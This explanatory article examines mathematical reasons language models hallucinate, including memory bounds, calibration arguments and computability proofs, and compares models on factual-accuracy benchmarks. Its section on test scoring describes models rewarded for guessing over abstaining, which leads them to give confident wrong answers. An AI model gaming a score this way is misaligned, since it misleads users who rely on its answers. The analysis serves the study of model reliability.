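A Bloomier filter is a table with somewhat more cells than the list has items. For each ISBN, a hash function picks several cells and produces a random string of bits called a mask. At each bit position, the filter outputs a 1 if an odd number of the bits in the mask and those cells are 1, and a 0 otherwise. For a listed ISBN, the output is the year in binary.

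To fill the table, the builder orders the books so that each has a cell that no earlier book uses. In that order, it sets each book's cell to the value that makes the book's result correct, which leaves the earlier books' results unchanged. Chazelle and colleagues show that a simple procedure will almost certainly find such an order if the table is large enough.

For an unlisted ISBN, the mask is unrelated to the table's contents, so the result is a random string of bits. If the cells hold exactly 7 bits, every possible string stands for some year, and the filter returns an arbitrary year for a book that doesn't exist. It returns the same year every time, so repeating the query would not expose the error.

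The builder can prevent most of these errors by adding k check bits to each cell and making them come out as zero for every listed book. A random result passes this check with probability 2^(−k). If the check fails, the filter reports the ISBN as unknown. The filter gives a year for about 0.8% of unlisted ISBNs with 7 check bits, and for about one in a million with 20. An error rate of ε_N therefore takes log₂(1/ε_N) check bits, the same number as in the 1978 bound, although the table's spare cells raise the total memory by a constant factor.

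### Abstaining takes memory too

To apply the theorem to questions, let the universe be all u possible questions, and let the known facts be the n questions the model should be able to answer. The model accepts a question by answering it and rejects it by saying "I don't know." The false-positive rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers, and the false-negative rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines.

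The memory formula covers any accept-or-reject decision that a model makes from its weights, so it applies to the choice of whether to answer, regardless of what the model says when it answers.

Storing the answers takes additional memory. By the counting argument for the 1978 bound, a memory state suits a list only if it answers every question on the list and gives the correct year, out of 128, for each. In a sparse universe, the minimum is therefore log₂(1/ε_N) + 7 bits per book. The table shows what this means for 100 million real ISBNs among ten trillion 13-digit numbers.

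| What the model must do | Bits per book | Total memory |
|---|---|---|
| Give the right year for real books and anything for other numbers | 7 | 88 MB |
| Also abstain on 99% of unused numbers | 13.6 | 171 MB |
| Also abstain on every unused number | 25.1 | 313 MB |

If the model must never answer a question about an unused number, recognising the real ISBNs takes more than twice as much memory as storing their years.

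A low false-positive rate on claims doesn't guarantee a low rate of false answers to questions. Suppose a model guesses one year for every unused number. If it judged claims that pair a number with a year, it would accept only one in 128 of the false claims about unused numbers, or 0.8%. But if it were asked for the year, it would give a false answer for every unused number.

### How the mix of questions changes what users see

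Let s be the share of users' questions that have known answers, and suppose the model is right whenever it answers one of these. The false share of its answers is then

(1−s)ε_N / [(1−s)ε_N + s(1−ε_K)].

The table shows the results for 10,000 questions to a model that answers 1% of unanswerable questions and declines 10% of answerable ones.

| Questions with known answers | Right answers | False answers | Abstentions | False share of answers |
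|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,100 | 10 | 1,890 | 0.12% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 5,450 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 9,811 | 52% |

The model is the same in every row. A librarian looking up books from the shelves would rarely see a false answer, while someone checking a long list of mostly invented references would see more false answers than right ones.

To bring the false share in the last row down to 1%, the model could answer only about one in 11,000 unanswerable questions. The minimum memory for deciding when to answer would rise from 5.5 to 11.6 bits per known fact.

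### When the model chooses what to claim

Someone who asks for a reading list or a biography lets the model choose which claims to make. Suppose the model picks at random, with equal probability, from all the claims it would accept, and there are a million non-facts for every fact. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, it accepts about one non-fact per fact, so about half of its output is false, even though it would judge almost any randomly chosen claim correctly.

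To limit false claims to 1% of its output, the model could accept only about one non-fact for every hundred facts. This takes at least 21.3 bits per fact, while an exact list takes 21.4. A model that generates freely in this way therefore needs almost as much memory as one that never accepts a false claim.

Instead of drawing evenly from everything it accepts, a model could store a few facts exactly and repeat only those, which would take little memory and produce no errors. Language models don't normally do this after pretraining, the initial stage in which they learn to predict text, because pretraining rewards them for covering the whole range of what people write.

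### Why good predictors invent facts

Kalai and Vempala worked out what this means for a model that generates text freely. They call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that probability in real text.

One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, a fact that may appear only once in the training text. The share of facts in a sample that appear exactly once, called the Good–Turing estimate, is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. If half of the lunch facts in the training text appear once, about half of the lunch facts in future text will be new.

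A calibrated model must therefore devote about half of what it generates about lunches to things it never saw in training. It can't tell the new truths from the plausible falsehoods, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that half will be false. In general,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The corrections shrink as the training text grows and as falsehoods outnumber facts by a wider margin. The simplest version of the bound also assumes that unseen claims are equally likely to be true on average.

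*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two conclusions that follow from this work. First, a calibrated model must hallucinate at least sometimes if the probability of new facts is larger than the error term. Second, the rate at which it hallucinates is approximately equal to that probability.

Miao and Kearns (2025) examined the relationship empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They drew only qualitative conclusions because the strength of each factor varied so much with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

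This argument doesn't explain invented book titles well. Publishers, authors and libraries usually mention a book many times, so few titles should appear only once. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need to hallucinate book titles and suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause. Guo and Li's theorem covers this case, since it applies even if the model has seen every fact thousands of times.

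### From generating text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues later connected free generation directly to the task of judging claims. They divide plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and turn a language model into a classifier. The classifier accepts a text if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. In their test, half of the examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in training, and half are random errors. If the classifier is wrong on a share err_iiv of these examples, the share of the model's own output that is false satisfies

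err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration. Because the test is half valid texts and half errors, 2 × err_iiv is simply ε_K + ε_N, with each valid text weighted by its frequency in training.

The proof adds up two sources of false output. If the classifier accepts a share ε_N of the possible errors, the model generates each of those errors with probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than ε_N of its output.

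The valid texts that the classifier rejects make up a share ε_K of real text. Texts below the threshold make up about the same share of a calibrated model's output. Each of those texts has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of the below-threshold share consists of errors.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying their probabilities by a single factor and then rescaling the probabilities of all texts to sum to 1 would reduce its loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has no such mismatch.

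The memory formula limits how small ε_K + ε_N can be. With 2 bits per fact in a sparse universe, the two rates add up to at least 24%. If every fact is equally common in training, a calibrated model with this much memory must be wrong in at least 24% of its output, apart from the two corrections. The error rate can be much higher. For example, a model that accepts all the facts and a quarter of the non-facts, and outputs each accepted claim with equal probability, is almost always wrong.

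Kalai and colleagues also extended the earlier result on facts seen once to models that receive questions and can abstain. If 20% of a billion training examples each give a birthday that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will be wrong on at least about 19% of questions. For country capitals, which appear many times, the result gives no minimum error rate, and models rarely get them wrong.

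### How a fixed database avoids errors

These results don't make hallucination inevitable for every model. Kalai and colleagues describe one made of a question-answer database and a calculator. It answers the questions in its database, does well-formed sums, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates. It isn't calibrated, because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text.

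*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, applies the inequality to two simpler models that make no errors. One always answers "I don't know", and the inequality holds for it because its miscalibration is close to 1. The other draws at random from all valid statements, and its miscalibration is zero when there are fewer valid statements than errors.

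A model can therefore be calibrated and free of errors if it has the whole set of valid statements. Kalai and colleagues show why a model trained on limited text doesn't have this set, and Guo and Li's theorem shows why a model with limited memory can't store it even if the training text contains all of it.

The database model is consistent with the memory theorem because it has enough memory to store an exact list of its questions. If it holds a million questions out of 10³⁰ possible ones, recognising them without error takes about 81 bits per question, or ten megabytes in total, plus the memory for the answers.

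Kalai and colleagues write in their summary of the paper that hallucinations are not inevitable because "language models can abstain when uncertain". The memory theorem implies that a model with too little memory to recognise every unknown question can avoid false answers only by also declining some known questions.

### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against that goal. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

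*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of this work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, with 20.6% of questions answered correctly to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered only 20.8% wrongly because it abstained more often.

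Under this kind of scoring, using memory for abstention also doesn't raise the score. Suppose half of a test's questions are about real ISBNs and half are about unused numbers. A Bloomier filter with no check bits gets every real ISBN right and every unused number wrong, and scores 0.5 on average. A filter with 7 check bits abstains on nearly all the unused numbers and also scores 0.5. A developer who cared only about this score would use the memory to store more years.

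If each wrong answer loses nine points, the first filter averages −4 points per question and the second about 0.46. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such penalties in the question. With a penalty of t/(1−t) points, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t, so a nine-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of 90%.

In February 2026, they tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce errors, each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of one point per error, the method raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also raised the other three models' scores.

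Without the method, all four models had negative average scores when the stated penalty was three or nine points, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining. Scoring that rewards abstention can lead a model to decline questions it can already identify as unknown. To identify more of them, it would have to store more information about which questions it can answer, or use its stored information better.

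### When real questions weaken the result

Guo and Li's false-positive rate gives every non-fact equal weight, while Kalai and colleagues' bound for questions weights each question by how often people ask it. The second weighting is closer to what users experience because people ask some questions far more often than others.

A model can benefit from some questions being asked more often than others if a few unanswerable questions account for most of its errors. Chazelle and colleagues give the example of airline passengers named David Nelson, many of whom faced extra security checks because their name resembled one on a watch list. The usual remedy is a list of exceptions. A Bloomier filter can serve the same purpose by storing such names with a value that marks them as harmless.

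Suppose 1,000 unused ISBNs, perhaps from a widely copied list of invented references, account for 90% of questions about unused numbers. Storing them as entries marked "no such book" would take about 14 bits each, or less than two kilobytes in total. If the filter previously answered 1% of questions about unused numbers, whether common or rare, it would now answer only 0.1% of them. But Chazelle and colleagues note that exception lists don't scale well once they are about as long as the list of real items.

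A model also needs less memory if people will only ask a limited set of questions, because its errors on other questions don't matter. The universe in the formula then shrinks to that set. If the set contains ten unanswerable questions for every answerable one, a model can avoid every false answer with 4.8 bits per known fact, plus the memory for the answers. With a million unanswerable questions for every answerable one, it needs 21.4 bits per known fact, plus the same memory for the answers.

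The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that zero errors require unlimited memory. It matters less for a low but nonzero error rate, because the memory needed for that hardly depends on the size of the universe as long as unanswerable questions far outnumber known facts.

It is also weak when people's questions are varied and hard to predict. Many questions about obscure people, papers or books may come up only once, so a developer can't list the unanswerable ones as exceptions in advance.

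## Other proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

Several other proofs conclude that language models must hallucinate, and none of them depends on limited memory. In these proofs, errors result from limits on what programs can compute, limits on what can be learned from examples, or the way a model combines its knowledge. The proofs also define hallucination differently, so a change that makes one proof inapplicable may leave another in force.

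### Questions built to defeat a model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer. It counts a model as hallucinating if the model still gets at least one question wrong however long it trains. The model can be any program that always finishes. It can use unlimited memory and train on any finite number of correct examples.

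The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It numbers all the possible questions, and also numbers every model in some class at every stage of its training, as version 1, version 2 and so on. It then chooses the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from version 1's output, the answer to question 2 differs from version 2's, and so on, which makes every version wrong at least once. If the answer to each question i differs from the outputs of all the first i versions, every version is wrong infinitely often. Version 3, for example, is wrong on question 3 and on every later question.

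All existing language models fit on one such list, because their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Therefore, there is a single set of correct answers that none of them can fully reproduce, although a program outside the list could compute them all.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that a model can't eliminate its hallucinations by reasoning step by step or checking its own answers, because the model and its checks together are still a program, so the same proof applies. A model with a search engine or a database can avoid this limit because it receives information beyond its training examples.

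The proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models, so it doesn't show that models fail on questions people ask. Xu and colleagues also name some natural tasks that are too hard for existing models, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-character alphabet. For n = 50, there are more than 10¹⁵ strings. But recalling a birthday or a book title takes very little computation, so this kind of limit can't explain why models get them wrong.

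Bowen Xu (2025) objects in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that real prompts have a limited length, so the number of possible questions is finite and a model with enough data and resources could store every answer. But a prompt of 20 tokens, each chosen from 50,000 possibilities, can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. A model that stored all the answers would be limited by memory instead of computation.

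### What abstention changes

When each question has only one correct answer, "I don't know" usually counts as an error. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) allows a system to abstain and asks how many questions it can still answer without ever being wrong.

A standard example from computability theory shows why there is a limit. Suppose a system must say whether a given program outputs "no" when run on its own text. The system may abstain if the program never finishes, but it must answer correctly if the program outputs "yes" or "no".

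If such a system existed, a programmer could write a program P that queries the system about whatever text P receives and outputs the system's answer, or "no" if the system abstains. The programmer could then run P on its own text. If the system answers "yes" or "no", P outputs the same answer, so the system was wrong. If the system abstains, P outputs "no", so the system failed to answer a question that it had to answer.

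Imamura applies the same idea to mathematics. In a sufficiently rich theory, no error-free program can answer "yes" for every provable statement and "no" for every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. This limit does not apply to simpler theories such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can settle every statement. Xu and colleagues still list this theory as one where language models are prone to hallucinate, because the time needed to settle a statement grows doubly exponentially with its length.

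Imamura describes the result as a worst-case theorem that doesn't estimate how often real models are wrong.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthen the diagonal argument by constructing one set of correct answers on which every possible program errs infinitely often. But they also prove that, given suitable training data, the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily small.

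Both results can hold because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many others, but users see an error only about once in a million queries.

The guarantee requires enough training questions, drawn independently from the same distribution as users' questions and each paired with an acceptable answer. To know in advance how many are enough, a developer also needs a limit on how often long questions occur. The guarantee requires no assumptions about grammar or meaning, and it holds even if no program could compute all the correct answers.

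The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that memorises its training examples and outputs an empty string for any other question. With enough examples, the next question is almost always one the program has already memorised.

The number of examples can be enormous. Suppose questions use only 26 letters and a space, and at most 0.5% of them are longer than 20 characters. By the formula in the proof, about 1.7 × 10³⁴ examples are enough to be 99% sure of an error probability below 1%. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in the amount of data without further assumptions about language. They expect real language to require far less data because it has regularities that a model can use, but random facts have no such regularities, so a model still has to see each one.

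Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the data or the algorithm must be the cause, not the diagonal argument. This is a strong reply to Xu and colleagues, because the diagonal argument gives no reason to expect errors on the questions people usually ask. But the rote memoriser has unlimited storage, so the reply doesn't apply to errors caused by limited memory.

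The memory theorem also allows errors to be rare, because a model needs only a finite amount of memory to achieve any positive false-positive rate, however many claims are possible. The rote memoriser needs far more memory than a filter because it must store an answer to almost every question people are likely to ask.

The acceptable error probability depends on the application. Suzuki and colleagues compare hallucination with data compression, where engineers accept a tiny risk of losing information. A model that gives medical advice may need a stricter standard.

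### Learning from true examples alone

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025) define the hallucination rate as the probability that a model's output isn't a fact. They ask whether a learner that sees only true examples can choose a model with a low rate.

In their main proof, claims are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner must choose one of two models. One outputs random numbers from the lower half, and the other from the upper half. Every number in one of the halves is true, while only a large but finite set of scattered numbers is true in the other. Training examples come equally often from both halves.

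Unless a number appears twice, the examples look the same whichever half is entirely true, so the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it picks a model with a hallucination rate of 100%, even though the other model makes no errors. For any number of examples, some choice of facts makes the learner pick the wrong model more than a third of the time.

With 1,000 examples, the proof uses far more than two million scattered facts, so repeats are unlikely. With many more examples, repeats would show which half contains the scattered facts, but the proof could then use a larger set. No amount of data is therefore enough for every set of facts, although more data helps with any particular set.

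A learner that isn't limited to the two models can avoid errors by repeating its training examples, but then it never produces anything new. To make new claims without errors, it needs some prior knowledge of which sets of claims could be the facts.

Wu and colleagues show that such a learner can succeed if the possible sets have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of claims in which every combination of true and false is possible. The learner needs more data as the VC dimension grows. When facts have no pattern, any n claims could be the true ones, so the VC dimension is n in a large universe. Even with this kind of prior knowledge, the learner therefore needs more examples as the number of facts grows.

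*Innovation* extends Kalai and Vempala's argument about new statements to models that aren't calibrated. If facts are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that makes new statements in 5% of its output will, on average, be wrong in nearly 5% of its output. More training data doesn't change this if the rate of new statements stays the same.

The result doesn't cover new statements that follow from known ones. A model that has learned the latitudes of Paris and Rome can correctly infer that Paris is farther north, even if that statement wasn't in its training data.

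### Covering every truth without stating a falsehood

In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced a mathematical model called language generation in the limit. A "language" is an infinite set of strings, which can stand for all true statements. An algorithm is given a list of candidate languages and receives more and more strings from one of them, without being told which. It must produce new strings from that same language. They found an algorithm that makes only finitely many errors for any countable list (one whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on).

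*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) adds a second requirement, called breadth, which means that the generator must be able to produce every unseen string in the language. The generator hallucinates if it can produce even one string outside the language.

Suppose one candidate language contains all integers, and the others contain all integers from 0 up, from −1 up, from −2 up, and so on. A cautious generator can output new positive numbers forever and never be wrong. A generator with breadth has to determine how far down the language goes. If the lowest example so far is −5, including −6 is an error if the language stops at −5, but leaving it out loses breadth if the language continues. Later examples can keep lowering the minimum, so the generator may never settle on the right set.

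Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a generator with breadth and no errors would reveal which candidate is the true language, because someone could check which strings the generator can produce and compare them with the candidates. But Gold and Angluin showed decades earlier that, for most interesting lists, no algorithm can identify the language from true examples alone. The original proof covers generators whose possible outputs a program can check, including models that produce one token at a time. Later work extended the result to other generators.

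A generator can avoid the obstacle that Kalavasis and colleagues identify by giving up some breadth. It can also achieve both goals for any countable list if it receives both true and false examples, labelled as such. Guo and Li's closed world provides this information because every claim outside the known facts counts as false, so the obstacle doesn't arise there.

The loss of breadth can be moderate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that makes finitely many errors and still produces at least half of the language. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the examples may include the other half, which the algorithm isn't allowed to repeat.

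Panigrahi and colleagues also study algorithms that may keep making errors forever, as long as errors stay below a fixed share of the output. For any rate above zero, such as 30%, they construct a list of languages that an algorithm can handle with that error rate but not with a lower one. For another list, every algorithm can face a language from which it never produces a correct string.

These results require uncountable lists. Any list of languages that computer programs can define is countable, so an algorithm can handle it with finitely many errors.

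### Combining what different parts of a model know

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge that can influence the answer. An ideal answer would meet four requirements:

- Each part reports its knowledge truthfully.
- The answer carries no more confidence than the parts supplied.
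- Every relevant part contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the reports can meet all four requirements when the parts hold the same fact and compete to assert it. The key step uses the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which implies that an auction that gets bidders to bid honestly and always picks the best outcome can't also balance its payments in every case.

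A second version of the proof uses probabilities. Suppose one part gave the correct next word a probability of 90% and another gave it 10%. Their average log loss is 1.74 bits. Averaging the two forecasts gives the correct word a probability of 50% and a loss of 1 bit. Karpowicz treats such a gap as confidence that the parts didn't supply. The gap disappears if both parts give the correct word the same probability.

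Under this definition, even a correct answer can be a hallucination if the model is more confident than its parts justify, so the theorem doesn't show that a model must produce false statements. In one of Karpowicz's examples, a model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. It can truthfully answer with just that, though the answer may disappoint the user.

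A developer can also compare an answer with outside evidence and reject anything the evidence doesn't support. This check depends on the quality of the evidence, since evidence can support a false answer.

### When the future differs from the training data

Bowen Xu distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts facts in its training data. In false generalisation, it wrongly extends what it has learned to a new case. He considers false memorisation correctable in principle but false generalisation inevitable in an open world, where the future may not resemble the past.

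He makes a philosophical argument rather than proving a new theorem. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which has been fed every day and expects this to continue, until the day it is slaughtered. He also uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is better than another without some assumption about future cases.

A model could avoid false generalisation by answering "I don't know" to everything new, but it would lose much of its usefulness. Xu gives the example of a system that has learned that 1+1=2 and x*2=x+x. People would expect it to work out 1*2 even if it had never seen the answer. A separate error-detection program would not solve the problem either, because it would also have to judge cases it had never seen.

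Xu, unlike Guo and Li, uses "closed world" to mean that future cases follow the same regularities as the training data. The memory theorem shows that false memorisation can also be unavoidable for a model with fixed memory. Correcting one fact may take up space that the model needs for other facts.

### Which limits matter in practice

The table compares the proofs by what would reduce or remove the errors, and by whether they say how often errors occur.

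| Proof | Does more memory help? | Does more data help? | Does abstention help? | How often do errors occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: computability | No | No | Only if the model declines every question outside its training data | Infinitely many errors exist, but no rate follows |
| Imamura: computability with abstention | No | No | Yes, but the model must decline some questions that have answers | No rate |
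| Wu and colleagues: true examples only | Only if the learner may store and repeat its examples | Yes, but no amount is enough for every set of facts | Not an option in the proof | 100% for the wrong model, which the learner picks over a third of the time in the worst case |
| *Innovation*: new statements | No | No, if the model keeps making new statements at the same rate | Yes, if it replaces new statements | Nearly as often as the model makes new statements |
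| Kalavasis and colleagues: full breadth | No | No, unless it includes false examples | Yes, but the model gives up breadth | No rate |
| Karpowicz: conflicting requirements | No | No | It avoids false answers but breaks another requirement | Measures excess confidence, not false answers |
| Xu: open world | Only for facts in the training data | Yes, but it can't guarantee correct generalisation | Yes, but the model loses useful inferences | No rate |
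| Guo and Li: limited memory | Yes | No | Yes, but the model also declines some known facts | Gives the lowest possible error rates for a given memory |

The computability proofs concern worst cases. They matter in practice when a task requires more computation than a model can do, but they don't explain why a model invents a book title. The proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Kalavasis and colleagues also rely on worst cases, but they are useful in practice because they show that true examples alone may not be enough to prevent hallucination. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback after pretraining can help by showing a model which statements are false.

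The open-world argument applies whenever people ask about events after a model's training ended, but it doesn't predict how often the model will be wrong. *Innovation* and the statistical bounds by Kalai and his co-authors give error rates, which depend on how much of a model's output goes beyond its training data. Only Guo and Li relate the error rate to the amount of information a model can hold.

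## What each way of reducing hallucination pays

According to Guo and Li's formula, a developer can reduce false answers by letting the model reject more claims or by giving it more memory for facts. Keeping the facts outside the weights avoids the memory limit, and ruling out more claims in advance shortens an exact list. Each approach has drawbacks, which tests from 2025 and 2026 have partly measured.

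### Declining more questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that counts wrong answers and refusals separately. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The models can't search or use other tools, and they are prompted to decline rather than answer wrongly. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

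The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. This differs from the theorem's false-positive rate because every question in the test has an answer.

The rate is also easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 86% in spring 2026, but the newsletter karozieminski pointed out that this didn't mean the model was wrong 86% of the time. It answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had measured at the time, and was wrong on 86% of the other 43%, or about 37% of all questions.

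The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on this version. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Questions and date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | "Hallucination rate" |
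|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | Original, November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Original, August 2026 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% |
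| Claude Fable 5 | Original, August 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Newer models have given more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5, right answers rose from 36% to 65% and wrong ones fell from 31% to 22%. GPT-5.5 also improved on GPT-5 in both measures. Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so some of the answers counted for Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8.

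These gains came from answering more questions correctly, not from declining more often. When Claude Fable 5 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 63% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The net score rewards a model for answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean Claude Fable 5's judgment got worse.

Gemini 4 Carbon made far fewer errors. It was wrong only about 5% of the time on the harder questions, and it still gave more right answers on them than any November 2025 model gave on the original set. Per hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

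There is no sign that publishing some of the test's questions, which models may then see in training, raised the scores. Artificial Analysis has published some of its questions and kept others private, and across 86 models the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public ones.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, which means it was wrong on about 2–4% of all questions. But its net score wasn't among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%. It probably declined nearly everything. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that always abstained would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tested.

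Some models could avoid many errors without losing any correct answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models on descriptions of people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of them correctly, but Llama was wrong on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama declined most of the rest, while Gemma declined almost nothing. Other models left many questions unanswered, and GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half.

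The developers' own tests also differ in what they measure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on 100Q-Hard, a set of hard factual questions. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly, was unsure on 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, answered 41% correctly.

OpenAI's rates are much lower because its test imitates ordinary ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. The figures for GPT-5.1 Thinking were 1.5% and 8.8%, slightly worse than those for the older GPT-5 Thinking. Newer models aren't always more accurate. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored higher than the more recent GPT-5 on *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short factual questions.

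Even a refusal can contain false information. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, so the right response is to decline. In a manual check of 64 refusals, the paper found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related concepts. Eleven of these, or 17% of the 64 refusals, included something false. Counting every refusal as free of errors therefore makes a model look more reliable than it is.

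The acceptable number of refusals depends on how the model is used. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a birthday, where a wrong answer usually does little harm but could be serious if a hospital needs the date to confirm a patient's treatment. A model can eliminate errors in any domain by declining enough questions and adding nothing to its refusals, but with little memory per fact it would also lose most of its right answers.

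### Giving facts more memory

For a model that accepts every fact, doubling the memory per fact squares the lowest possible false-positive rate. Going from 2 to 4 bits per fact lowers the limit from 25% to 6.25%, and going from 8 to 16 bits lowers it from 0.4% to 0.0015%.

Making the whole model larger is the simplest way to add memory, but it helps only if training uses the space for facts. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience questions, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that its size might be the reason. Elon Musk had said it had 3 trillion parameters, possibly more than GPT-5. Grok 4 still gave as many wrong answers as right ones. The models compared differed in both size and training, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

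A memory layer adds storage without making the rest of the network larger. It is a table of learned entries, each with a learned key. For each token, the model compares a query with the keys and reads only the few entries that match best. A developer can therefore add many parameters with little extra computation, although the hardware still has to hold the table. In the theorem, the table counts as part of the weights. A memory layer reduces the computation needed to use each stored bit, but the model needs just as many bits for a given error rate.

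Fine-tuning can instead direct existing memory to the facts that matter. Guo and Li argue that extra training on random facts should reduce hallucination for this reason. Their adapters stored about 3.5 bits for each of 10,000 random 13-digit numbers. Even if a model used those bits perfectly, it would mistake about 9% of false numbers for facts.

An exact list of the same 10,000 numbers takes about 31 bits per number, or 39 kilobytes. To hold it, the larger of Guo and Li's adapters would need to store 1.5 bits per parameter. Tan and colleagues stored more than that per parameter in adapters on a smaller model, so the list could probably fit. Zero errors is therefore possible in principle for a fixed list of this size, but ordinary training did not come close.

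It would also be hard to confirm that a fine-tuned model had a false-positive rate of zero. If it correctly rejected a million random numbers in a row, a tester could be about 95% confident that the rate was below three in a million. But there are ten trillion 13-digit numbers, so a model just below that rate would still accept nearly 30 million false ones. A program that searches a stored list doesn't have this problem, because anyone can check the list and the code.

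A developer who fine-tunes a model also has to train it again when facts change. If the model has no spare capacity, new facts displace something else it has stored. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but it can change answers to unrelated questions unless the developer switches it off for them.

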